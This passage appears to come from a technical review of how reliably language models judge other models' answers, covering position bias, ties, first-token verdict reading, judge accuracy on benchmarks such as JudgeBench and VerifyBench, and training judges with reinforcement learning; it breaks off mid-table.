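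Allowing ties can make a judge seem more consistent by one measure and less consistent by another. Zarei and colleagues tested four judges, each with the article before the summaries and after them. Adding a tie option reduced strict reversals in seven of the eight settings but raised total disagreement in six. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, strict reversals fell from 27.1% of pairs to 12.8%, but the judge declared a tie in exactly one order on another 26.4%, so total disagreement rose to 39.2%.

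A judge can also become more consistent by declaring ties instead of picking winners. When Zarei and colleagues had the judges compare the summaries on separate criteria, write an analysis first and declare ties if needed, total disagreement between the two orders fell in every setting. But the judges declared a tie in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner both times in only 9% to 29%. On a test with known answers, JudgeBench's rule would give no credit for a tie in both orders.

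Ties may also explain why Norman and colleagues report some position biases that are too large for the matching flip rates. They measure position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts won by the first answer. On MT-Bench, MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of only 2.0 points but a flip rate of 18.1%, which looks like another case of flips cancelling out. Without ties, however, the bias can't exceed half the flip rate, yet it does for nine of the 17 judges with both figures. Qwen 3 8B, for example, had a bias of 19.2 points and a flip rate of 18.9%. MT-Bench allows ties, and if they count in the total, they pull the first answer's share below 50% even for a judge that favours neither position. The two figures also come from separate runs, which could explain small mismatches but hardly one as large as Qwen 3 8B's.

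When a tie can be the correct verdict, random guessing among the three options is right a third of the time. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) uses this baseline for judging software tasks. On code translation, GPT-4o was 57.3% accurate, well above chance, but its verdicts agreed across the two orders on only 13.3% of pairs, well below chance. With so little agreement, accuracy averaged over both orders could be at most 56.7%, so the reported figure probably comes from one order only.

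Scoring also needs a rule for unreadable verdicts. Tan and colleagues could not extract a choice from 246 of the 700 judgments by one version of the Prometheus 2 judge, which gave replies such as "10/10", "Neither A nor B" and "3". (Their text gives the figure as 215, but their table shows that as the number of verdicts for answer B.) For general-purpose models with the longer prompt, they let the judge keep writing if it had not reached a verdict.

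Nandakishore instead replaces unreadable replies with the first valid label and flags them. If that label stands for the first answer, a judge whose replies are unreadable in both orders will appear to prefer the first slot, and the pair will count as half correct in its mean accuracy. Leaving such pairs out avoids both effects, but it can overstate the judge's accuracy if those pairs are the hardest.

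### When the right answer is always in the same place

A test that shows each pair only once needs to vary the position of the right answer. Norman and colleagues found that the standard program for loading RewardBench puts every right answer first. With that arrangement, a judge that always picks the first answer scores 100%, and the judge in the 100-pair example scores 85% instead of 75%.

Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is also uninformative under this arrangement. If the correct label is "first" for every pair, a judge's agreement with the labels is exactly what chance predicts from how often it picks the first answer, so kappa is zero however accurate the judge is. For this reason, Norman and colleagues had predicted a kappa of at most 0.05 on RewardBench. When they randomised the order of each pair, kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

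Randomising the order takes half as many judgements as showing every pair twice, and the expected score is still the mean accuracy. But you can't tell which verdicts would flip, and the score is less precise. In the 100-pair example, randomising the order of the 30 pairs whose verdicts flip is alone enough to give the score a 95% margin of error of about 5 points either way.

An uneven answer key can cause a similar problem when a model marks one answer at a time. Nandakishore included a baseline that always gives the first available label. It scored 50% on the tests with pairs, where each pair appeared in both orders. On HaluEval, which tests whether a text contains made-up information, it scored 58.1% because the first label was correct for that share of the items. Each HaluEval item has only one text to judge, so the higher score didn't come from preferring one answer over another.

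The CLM model that had been almost perfectly consistent on pairs gave every HaluEval item the same label, and so also scored 58.1%. That score is significantly above 50% in a statistical test, even though the model had not distinguished true texts from false ones. A more useful baseline than 50% is the share of the most common label. Sensitivity and specificity would also have shown the problem, since one would be 100% and the other 0%.

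### Taking the verdict from the first token

Flip rates also depend on how researchers read the verdict. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A researcher can save time by comparing only the first-token scores of the two labels, such as "X" and "Y", and taking the label with the higher score as the verdict. This always gives a verdict, even if the model was about to write something else, such as the first word of an explanation.

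Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, compared this forced reading with the verdicts judges give when they can write a full reply. They tested five models with at most 8 billion parameters on 620 JudgeBench pairs and the 419 LLMBar pairs. The prompt asked for exactly one character. For the full reply, they let the judge write up to 500 tokens and searched the text for phrases such as "the answer is X". If they found none, they tried again with a limit of 1,500 tokens.

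A judge counted as compliant on a pair if its top-scoring first token was one of the two labels in both orders. On JudgeBench, the three judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 family were noncompliant on 12% to 49% of pairs. The other two judges, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, were compliant on nearly all pairs.

The researchers then combined the 924 uncommitted pairs from the Qwen3 judges:

| How the verdict was read | Pairs that flipped | Flip rate |
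|---|---|---|
| Forced reading of the first token | 829 | 89.7% |
| Full reply | 439 | 47.5% |

In 827 of the 829 flips under the forced reading, the judge picked the answer shown first in both orders, as a judge that always picks the first answer would. The full replies had a flip rate close to the 50% expected from a judge that flips a coin.

Both kinds of guesser have a mean accuracy of 50%, which explains why accuracy hardly changed. The forced reading turned pairs that had been right twice or wrong twice into pairs where the judge picked the first slot twice. Mean accuracy depends only on the difference between *c* and *w*, so it stays the same if both fall by the same amount. Villuri and colleagues tested ten combinations of judge, test and labels, and accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of them. The largest change was 6.7 points.

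They conclude that the forced reading misleads people who audit judges more than people who use them. This is true for mean accuracy, but if mean accuracy stays the same, consistent accuracy falls by half of any rise in the flip rate. In the worst case, Qwen3-8B with the labels X and Y, the forced reading raised the flip rate on JudgeBench from 51.1% to 73.1%, which would lower consistent accuracy by 11 points. A user who always puts one system's answers first would also give that system an unfair advantage.

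Compliance can vary with the labels and the benchmark. On JudgeBench, Qwen3-8B was compliant on 50.6% of pairs with the labels X and Y and 67.6% with 1 and 2. On LLMBar, it was compliant on 100% with X and Y. Even when a judge is compliant, its first token may not match its final verdict. In samples of compliant pairs from four judges, the full reply favoured the other answer in 0% to 5.5% of cases.

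Villuri and colleagues suggest using the first token when it is one of the labels and asking for a full reply only when it isn't. In their tests, this avoided 85.5% of the full replies. They could measure the effect on flips only in the Qwen3 family, with its reasoning mode turned off. They found no published position-bias figure that relied on a forced reading. However, the popular AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark calculates its main score from the probabilities of a single token.

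## How often judges choose the right answer over a wrong one

In the first JudgeBench results, GPT-4o picked the right answer in both presentation orders on just over half of the 350 pairs. By 2026, the best judges were choosing the right answer about 95% of the time. Most of that rise reflects better judging, but researchers have also changed how they score the judges.

### The first results

Tan and colleagues tested GPT-4o with two prompts. With the short one, which asks only for the label of the better answer, it scored 50.9%. The longer one, from the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard, tells the judge to answer the question itself before comparing the two answers, and GPT-4o scored 56.6% with it. Its score was 6 to 9 points higher with the longer prompt in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, but it judged one fewer coding pair correctly. JudgeBench's rule for ties may account for some of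 the gain, since only the longer prompt allows ties.

They then kept the longer prompt and changed the judge:

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.3% | 45.9% | 44.6% | 33.3% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| o3-mini (low) | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.9% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
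| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 73.1% |
| o1-preview | 66.2% | 79.6% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 75.4% |
| o3-mini (high) | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |

The last four are reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they reply. "Low" and "high" set how much o3-mini thinks. The higher setting added 20 points in reasoning and 17 in coding, but fewer than 5 in knowledge. Thinking longer can help a judge work out a logic puzzle, but it can't supply a fact the judge never learned. Wrong labels, which are most common in the knowledge section, may also lower scores there.

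### Scores in 2026

Norman and colleagues tested 21 general-purpose models in March and April 2026. Each judge compared answers from three test sets: 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench, the 350 from JudgeBench and 2,981 from RewardBench. The accuracy scores come from one verdict per pair. In separate runs, the researchers repeated and swapped pairs to measure stability and bias, which brought the total to about 541,000 judgments. Here are some of the results:

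| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 94.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 86.8% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.1% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.6% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 89.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 64.5% | 82.9% |

GPT-4o's 66.7% doesn't mean that it had improved on the 56.6% in the earlier table, because Tan and colleagues scored consistent accuracy.

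Subtracting half of a judge's flip rate from its accuracy gives a rough estimate of its consistent accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's 67.6% becomes about 49%, close to the 50.0% that Tan and colleagues measured for the same model. GPT-5.4's 81.2% becomes about 76%, so it no longer appears to match o3-mini (high). Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly ever changed its verdict, so it stays at about 95%. The gap between weak and strong judges is wider on this stricter measure.

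The scores also leave out some verdicts. Norman and colleagues say they exclude ties, and 96.4% can't be a share of all 350 pairs, since 337 right verdicts would be 96.3% and 338 would be 96.6%. Their chance-corrected scores seem to count the missing verdicts as errors. If so, and if the right answer comes first in about half the pairs, those scores imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro made no choice on about 5% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 on about 2%. Counting these as wrong would lower Gemini's score to about 92% and Claude's to about 94%, which would put Claude ahead.

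Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited built-in reasoning in most of the models that have it, so these scores may understate what the models can do. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested newer judges, one of them both with and without reasoning:

| Judge | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 (one right answer in four) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, no reasoning | 70.1% | 74.2% | 76.2% |
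| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4% | 87.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | 89.6% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |

Subramanian also cites an earlier result of 93.1% on JudgeBench for GPT-6.

The JudgeBench and LLMBar figures are on another scale. Each judge gave a probability along with its verdict, and Subramanian averaged the probabilities from the two orders to get one decision per pair. A judge that changes its verdict when the order changes can still get full credit for the pair if it is more confident in the right verdict than in the wrong one.

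JudgeBench no longer shows much about which of the best judges is better, because at 95% accuracy the margin of error is about 2.3 points, even before allowing for wrong labels. *RankJudge* (2026), which uses longer conversations, still finds large differences. It rates judges on the Elo scale used in chess, from 762 for the small open model gpt-oss-20b to 1959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 reached 1867, but it also generated and checked the test items, which may have helped it. Claude Opus 4.7 reached only 1510, although its predecessor had nearly tied with Gemini on JudgeBench. Opus 4.7 may have checked less, since it wrote 549 tokens per comparison and Gemini wrote 1,723. But many middling judges wrote 7,000 to 10,000, so writing more did not guarantee a high rating.

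### Judging code

JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs are too few to show how well models judge code. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has 5,352 pairs built from contest problems in LiveCodeBench. The judge has to decide without running any code.

| Task | What the judge sees | What decides the label | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | A problem and two programs | Unit tests | 2,103 |
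| Code repair | A problem, a faulty program, its error message and two fixes | Unit tests | 2,409 |
| Test generation | A problem and two test cases, each with an input and an expected output | The known output for that input | 840 |

The answers come from models stronger than GPT-4o, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the mistakes should be subtler. Each of the 26 judges saw every pair in both orders and had to pick a winner. The scores are mean accuracy, and random guessing would give 50%.

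| Judge | Reasoning model | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Yes | 79.1% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.0% | 65.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus-14B | No | 59.1% | 62.8% | 49.3% | 57.0% |
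| Self-Taught-70B | No | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% | 56.4% |

Reasoning models did much better. Qwen3-8B beat Self-Taught-70B by 9 points on average, even though Self-Taught-70B is almost nine times as large and was trained to judge. But the reasoning models are also mostly newer, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Jiang and colleagues also report results by difficulty. On the hard code-generation pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 44%, which is worse than guessing. But a pair counts as hard if few of the strongest judges got it right, so the low scores partly reflect how the researchers picked the pairs.

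Swapping the order of the answers changed a judge's accuracy by up to 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on all three tasks when the right answer came second. Qwen3-32B did better in code generation when the right answer came first and in code repair when it came second, so a correction that suits one task could reduce accuracy on the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy changed least. These are net differences, so the flip rates may be higher. In a later version of the paper, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also renamed variables and added misleading comments, and found that all the models were sensitive to such changes.

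Which model wrote the code affected the judges' scores even more than the order did. Twelve judges averaged 79% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jiang and colleagues suspect that coding style or formatting sways the judges. A simpler explanation is that the set, like JudgeBench, keeps only problems that the model writing the code solves inconsistently, and those problems are harder when the model is stronger.

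The judges did worse when they scored each program separately from 1 to 5, mainly because they gave both programs the same score in 37% to 60% of pairs. QwQ-32B was right on 46% of the code-generation pairs, wrong on 7% and tied on 47%. Counting each tie as half right, its accuracy was 69%, compared with 77% when it judged both programs together.

Another test is closer to how developers use judges. The judge had to prefer a correct program to every incorrect one among five attempts at a problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 82% of cases when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the programs, but in only 42% when Gemini wrote them itself.

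### Judging against a supplied text

Many AI systems answer questions from documents they are given, so a judge has to compare their answers with those documents. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of such answers. The judge first checks whether each answer refuses only when the text lacks the information, then whether it is faithful to the text, then whether it is complete, and finally whether it is concise. Some pairs are labelled from human ratings. In others, a language model wrote one of the answers to be deliberately flawed.

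The best of 20 judges was OpenAI's o1, which was right in both orders on 55.3% of pairs. Coin-flipping would give 25%. Its results varied widely:

| What makes the right answer better | Questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| It answers, and the text has the information | 96.0% | Not tested |
| It refuses, and the text lacks the information | 48.4% | Not tested |
| It is more faithful to the text | 84.4% | 59.2% |
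| It is more complete | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| It is more concise | 15.3% | 27.0% |

Conciseness, which isn't a matter of correctness, lowers the average a lot. Without those two groups, o1 averages 67%. The second row is more worrying because, when given an honest refusal and a made-up answer, o1 chose the refusal in both orders less than half the time.

MiniCheck-7B, a small specialised model that only detects unsupported claims, did better on one group of pairs, picking the more faithful summary in 70.4% of them. Like reward models, though, it can't lose points when the answers are swapped.

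Xu and colleagues also checked whether judges were right for the right reasons. They had GPT-4o read the explanations that six judges gave for their correct verdicts and decide whether each judge had applied the right criterion. Counting only the correct verdicts that passed this check lowered accuracy by about 20 points on average. GPT-4o makes mistakes as a judge too, so the true drop could be larger or smaller.

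### Is judging easier than solving?

Judging looks easier than solving, because the judge is shown the right answer and only has to reject the wrong one. Tan and colleagues tested this by having four models also solve JudgeBench's questions. Each cell below gives the share of questions the model solved, followed by its score as a judge.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All |
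|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 / 50.6 | 53.1 / 54.1 | 58.9 / 75.0 | 73.8 / 59.5 | 54.6 / 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0 / 62.3 | 62.2 / 66.3 | 60.7 / 66.1 | 88.1 / 64.3 | 64.6 / 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1 / 55.8 | 63.3 / 54.1 | 67.9 / 69.6 | 66.7 / 50.0 | 57.7 / 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 / 49.4 | 42.9 / 42.9 | 37.5 / 64.3 | 64.3 / 26.2 | 40.3 / 47.1 |

(The paper prints Llama's solving scores for reasoning and mathematics the other way round, but 63.27% is a possible share of the 98 reasoning questions and not of the 56 mathematics ones.)

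Overall, the models judged answers about as well as they solved problems. But all four were better at judging mathematics than at solving it, and 14 to 38 points worse at judging code than at writing it. Tan and colleagues suggest that errors in mathematics are easier to spot. A judge can also work out a number and look for it in the two answers, whereas after writing its own program it still has to decide whether a different program works, and it can't run either one.

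A model with similar totals for solving and judging is also judging less well than it could, because guessing can earn points when judging but rarely when writing code. GPT-4o solved 73.8% of the coding questions. If it had judged all of those correctly and flipped a coin for the rest, it would have been right in both orders on about 80% of the coding pairs, but it was right on only 59.5%. *S2J* (2025) calls this the solve-to-judge gap and reports that models often misjudge answers to problems they can solve. It also found that better solvers make better judges and that models with similar solving ability judge about equally well. Solving ability therefore seems to limit how well a model can judge, though models can fall short of that limit.

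The weakness in coding isn't permanent, since o3-mini (high) judged all 42 coding pairs correctly. CodeJudgeBench suggests that learning to solve problems can help a judge more than training it to judge. Three of its judges started from the same reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B:

| Judge | Further training | Average on CodeJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 64.7% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | Solving mathematics problems, then coding problems | 73.9% |
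| DeepCoder-14B | Solving coding problems | 66.0% |
| RM-R1-14B | Judging | 63.1% |

The 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 also scored lower than the model it probably started from, at 62.6% compared with 67.7%. Jiang and colleagues think this is because the data for training judges mostly records general human preferences and contains little code.

Giving a judge someone else's solution also helps. Subramanian tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each option in a single step without writing anything. On JudgeBench they scored from 67% to 85%. When GPT-5.6 first wrote a short reference answer for each question, 11 of the 14 scored from 90% to 93%, about as well as GPT-5.6 did with reasoning. Their main limitation had been not knowing the answer. On RewardBench 2, where many of the prompts have no single right answer, the reference made the best decision models worse.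 For example, d1-ultra fell from 86.7% to 79.1%.

Four of the decision models also judged the JudgeBench pairs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote, and they scored 5 to 9 points lower than on GPT-4o's pairs. Because these four models wrote neither set, the result supports the earlier estimate that Claude's pairs are harder for every judge.

### What written reasoning adds

The clearest evidence comes from running one model with and without reasoning. GPT-5.6's score on JudgeBench rose from 84.4% to 93.1%. The effect was larger for Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough for a laptop, which rose from 65.6% to 84.0% when it could write up to 4,000 tokens first. That brought it level with GPT-5.6 without reasoning, but a typical judgment took almost two minutes. (The higher Qwen score comes from one order only.)

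Training a model on another model's reasoning may not be enough to make it a better judge. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3.3 70B with a version that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its R1 model. On JudgeBench, the original had a consistent accuracy of 48.6% and the reasoning version 46.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on a larger set of 12,700 pairs, each shown in one order, the original scored 65.7% and the reasoning version 71.1%.

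Long reasoning can also leave no room for the verdict. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge that scored 88.3% on JudgeBench, but only 83.7% when its output was limited to 4,096 tokens. Some replies hit the limit before reaching a verdict.

### Training judges on known answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can also train judges, by rewarding them for picking the answer known to be better. Whitehouse and colleagues trained their J1 judges this way on 22,000 pairs of answers. About 5,000 pairs contain a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. For the other 17,000, which start from real user requests, a language model altered each request and answered the altered version, and that answer served as the worse one. The judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, but the reward depended only on whether the verdict was right.

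Training Llama 3.3 70B as a judge with reinforcement learning raised its consistent accuracy on JudgeBench from 48.6% to 60.0%. An earlier method that trained on the same pairs without this kind of reinforcement learning reached 56.6%. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general reasoning model with no special training as a judge, scored 68.9%. The Llama judge learned to list criteria, write its own reference answer and check the two answers again, without being shown how to reason.

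The detailed results for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B show what improved. Mean accuracy here is the average of the published scores for the two presentation orders.

| Judge on JudgeBench | Mean accuracy | Consistent accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 54.9% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| J1 8B | 57.3% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| J1 8B, rewarded only if right in both orders | 58.4% | 45.4% | 26.0% |
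| J1 70B | 70.7% | 60.0% | 20.6% |

The basic training raised the small model's consistent accuracy by almost 10 points but its mean accuracy by only 2.4. The model mostly learned to give the same verdict in both orders, and it became only slightly better at choosing the right answer.

Training raised the larger model's accuracy from 65.7% to 72.9% on the set of 12,700 pairs, where the judge sees each pair once. Its accuracy rose 13 points on competition mathematics and 5 on graduate-level science questions. The mathematics training pairs came from the same collection as the mathematics test, so some of the mathematics gain may not carry over to other kinds of problem.

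Singh and colleagues studied how well such training carries over, using olympiad-style mathematics and MMLU-Pro questions. They trained three models as judges on answers from older, weaker models, then tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On the mathematics questions, accuracy fell for every judge and every training method. Retraining on the stronger models' answers raised accuracy, and the retrained judges still did well on the older answers. All the judges also did worse on questions that had not appeared in training, even when the answers came from the same models. A trained judge's score on a fixed test set can therefore overstate how well it will judge answers to new questions or from newer models.

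## How often judges mark a single answer correctly

In single-answer marking, a judge's accuracy depends heavily on whether it can match the answer to a key or has to work out for itself whether the answer is right. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, gave the same judges both tasks, using 2,000 answers to reasoning questions, half of them right:

| Judge | With the key | Without the key |
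|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.0% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.4% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1% | 64.1% |

Random guessing would score 50%. Having the answer key mattered more than model size. Qwen3-8B with the key scored far higher than the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 without it, which scored 80.2%.

### Matching an answer to the key

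Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, deliberately chose an easy version of marking a single answer. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, each with a list of acceptable short answers. The judge saw the question, the list and one answer, and replied "correct" or "incorrect". The right verdict was rarely in dispute, as individual human graders matched the majority human verdict 98.5% of the time.

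Thakur and colleagues used Scott's pi to measure agreement, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does. The humans scored 0.96, and the three best judges scored 0.87 or 0.88. Llama 3 8B matched the human verdict on more than 80% of answers but scored only 0.59.

Most judges were too lenient. To measure this, Thakur and colleagues assume that a judge gives the right verdict with probability *P*c, and that in the remaining cases it marks the answer correct with probability *P*+. Sensitivity and specificity follow from these two numbers:

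sensitivity = *P*c + (1 − *P*c) × *P*+

specificity = *P*c + (1 − *P*c) × (1 − *P*+)

| Judge | *P*c | *P*+ | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 96% | 91% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 99% | 88% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 96% | 74% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 100% | 66% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 74% | 94% |

The last two columns are estimates from a simple model of the judge, so direct counts could differ. The judges are lenient, except for JudgeLM, a small model trained for judging.

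Judges had the most trouble with vague answers. Among wrong answers from one weak model, GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of those that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that weren't specific enough. One question asks for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey. The human graders rejected an answer that gave the last three as "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" because the numerals were missing. Many people would accept that answer, so GPT-4 Turbo may look lenient partly because the human graders were strict.

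Judges also make mistakes on answers that should be easy to mark. Thakur and colleagues submitted the word "Sure" as the answer to every question, and some judges, including Llama 2 70B, accepted it many times. Some also rejected answers copied word for word from the answer key. Later models still accept empty answers, though less often. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which the answer was a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama 3 70B accepted these answers 80.6% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%.

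### Harder answers to compare

VerifyBench tests judges on 1,000 questions from 41 sources. The answers are split equally among numbers, mathematical expressions, multiple choice and free text. Yan and colleagues collected answers from 22 models, and at least two people labelled each answer correct or incorrect. The best judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, had an accuracy of 95.9%, compared with 93.2% for GPT-4o. The popular answer-matching program math-verify scored 85.6% on numbers but only 51.6% on free text.

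Some of the judges' errors resemble those of a program that matches answers against the key. The judges often rejected correct answers that listed values in a different order from the key or left an expression unsimplified. GPT-4o scored 94.8% on numerical answers overall, 87.1% on numerical answers with several values, and 78.1% on equations.

Yan and colleagues trained a small model with different judges marking its answers. The judges that did well on VerifyBench produced larger gains in mathematics, while training with a weak judge could leave the model worse than it was before training.

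Yan and colleagues also made a harder set. They had five good judges mark about 1.45 million new answers and looked for cases where the judges split three to two. After human labelling, 1,000 of these remained:

| Judge or program | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| CompassVerifier-32B, trained to check answers | 92.6% | 87.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.2% | 86.6% |
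| math-verify | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% | 54.7% |
| Rejecting every answer | 50.0% | 70.9% |

The last row is not in the published comparison, but it affects how the other rows should be read. Only 291 of the 1,000 hard answers are right, so a program that rejects everything would judge 709 correctly, and GPT-4o did barely better than that. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse, but it was one of the five judges that Yan and colleagues used to find the hard cases. On each case, at least two of the five were wrong, so their average accuracy could be no higher than 60% when the set was made.

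Yan and colleagues say right answers are scarce because larger models tend to accept wrong ones. That may be so, but the balance also depends on how many of the 1.45 million answers were wrong to begin with.

On more ordinary material, developers who check their judge against people usually report high agreement. In *DocScope* (2026), a test with questions about long documents, Qwen3.6-Plus agreed with the human verdict on 97.3% of 150 answers. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests the memory of AI agents, the judge agreed with the human verdict on 92.7% of 300 answers. Because the samples are small, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

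The leniency that Thakur and colleagues found is common but not universal. Gupta and Joshi cite AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

### When the judge disagrees with the key

A judge with the key in front of it may still rely on its own knowledge. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing the keys to factual questions with wrong ones. They wrote one answer to match the original key and another to match the replacement, and told the judge to grade by whichever key it saw. On science questions, with a replacement drawn at random from other answers of the same type, the accuracies were:

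| Judge | Original key | Replaced key |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |

A judge would score 50% with the replacement key if it rejected every answer, and 0% if it ignored the key and marked answers by whether they were actually correct. The judges failed mainly by rejecting answers that matched the replacement key.

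The judges could follow the instructions when the answer key didn't conflict with their own answers. Accuracy hardly fell when the researchers used a judge's mistaken answer as the replacement key. Larger models, more detailed instructions, worked examples and requests to reason step by step didn't reliably help. But models with built-in reasoning did far better, so the problem seems to be shrinking with newer judges.

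Random replacement is also a severe test because some of the keys are absurd. One names a person who has never played football as the answer to a question about a goalkeeper, and a judge could reasonably take that for a mistake. With plausible wrong keys, GPT-4o scored 77.1% on the science questions. Plausible wrong keys are closer to what happens when a fact has changed since the judge's training and the key reflects the change.

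A correct reference answer can also mislead a judge if it is only one of many acceptable answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on 500 pairs as 91.9% with a reference answer, 85.2% with background knowledge instead, and 64.5% with neither. The reference helped partly because the correct answers in this test repeat it. On summaries, which can be good in many different ways, a reference led the judge to flag more error-free sentences as wrong, though the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

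### The order of the key and the answer

Order also affects single-answer marking, because the prompt can show the reference answers before or after the answer being marked. If the judge confuses the two, it marks the wrong text. Thakur and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some judges accepted "Sure", a reply unrelated to the question. The judges may have marked one of the reference answers instead.

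Confusing the key with the answer could affect a judge's verdict even when both texts are sensible. If the key is "Edward VI" and the answer is "Edward", the answer leaves out the number. If the judge swapped them, the answer would seem to match the key and add a detail, which is easier to accept.

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, guard against such effects by asking twice. They used a scoring method from the software library RAGAS, in which two prompts show the key and the answer in different orders. Each time, the judge gives 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match or 4 for an exact match. The final score is the average of the two after dividing each by 4:

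score = (*S*₁/4 + *S*₂/4) / 2

If the judge gives 4 in one order and 0 in the other, the final score is 0.5. Two partial matches also give 0.5, so keeping both scores would show whether the judge's marks disagreed or were both partial. With a simple correct-or-incorrect mark, the developer would also need a rule for cases where the two orders disagree.

Han and colleagues tested 54 judges this way on 1,994 answers, each also marked by three people. The average kappa between two human graders was 0.80, and the best judges reached 0.81. Several open models from 2024 were among the best, which suggests that comparing an ordinary answer with a key no longer requires a leading model. However, these scores were averaged across orders, so a developer who uses only one order may get less reliable marks.

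When the answer key lists several acceptable answers, their order can also affect the verdict. Thakur and colleagues showed judges the same list in three orders. The larger judges almost always gave the same verdict each time, while most of the smaller ones changed theirs more often.

### Marking without a key

Leniency is a bigger problem when there is no answer key. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied a task for which no complete key could exist. They took 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students and had 14 language models write feedback to help the students fix them. All 14 models then judged one another's comments as valid or invalid.

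To check the verdicts, human experts labelled nearly 6,000 comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid. Four in five of these made incorrect suggestions, and the rest referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones.

Ordinary accuracy hides this because invalid comments are so rare. The table below works out what it would be for a judge at the edge of both ranges, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the one clear exception:

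| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
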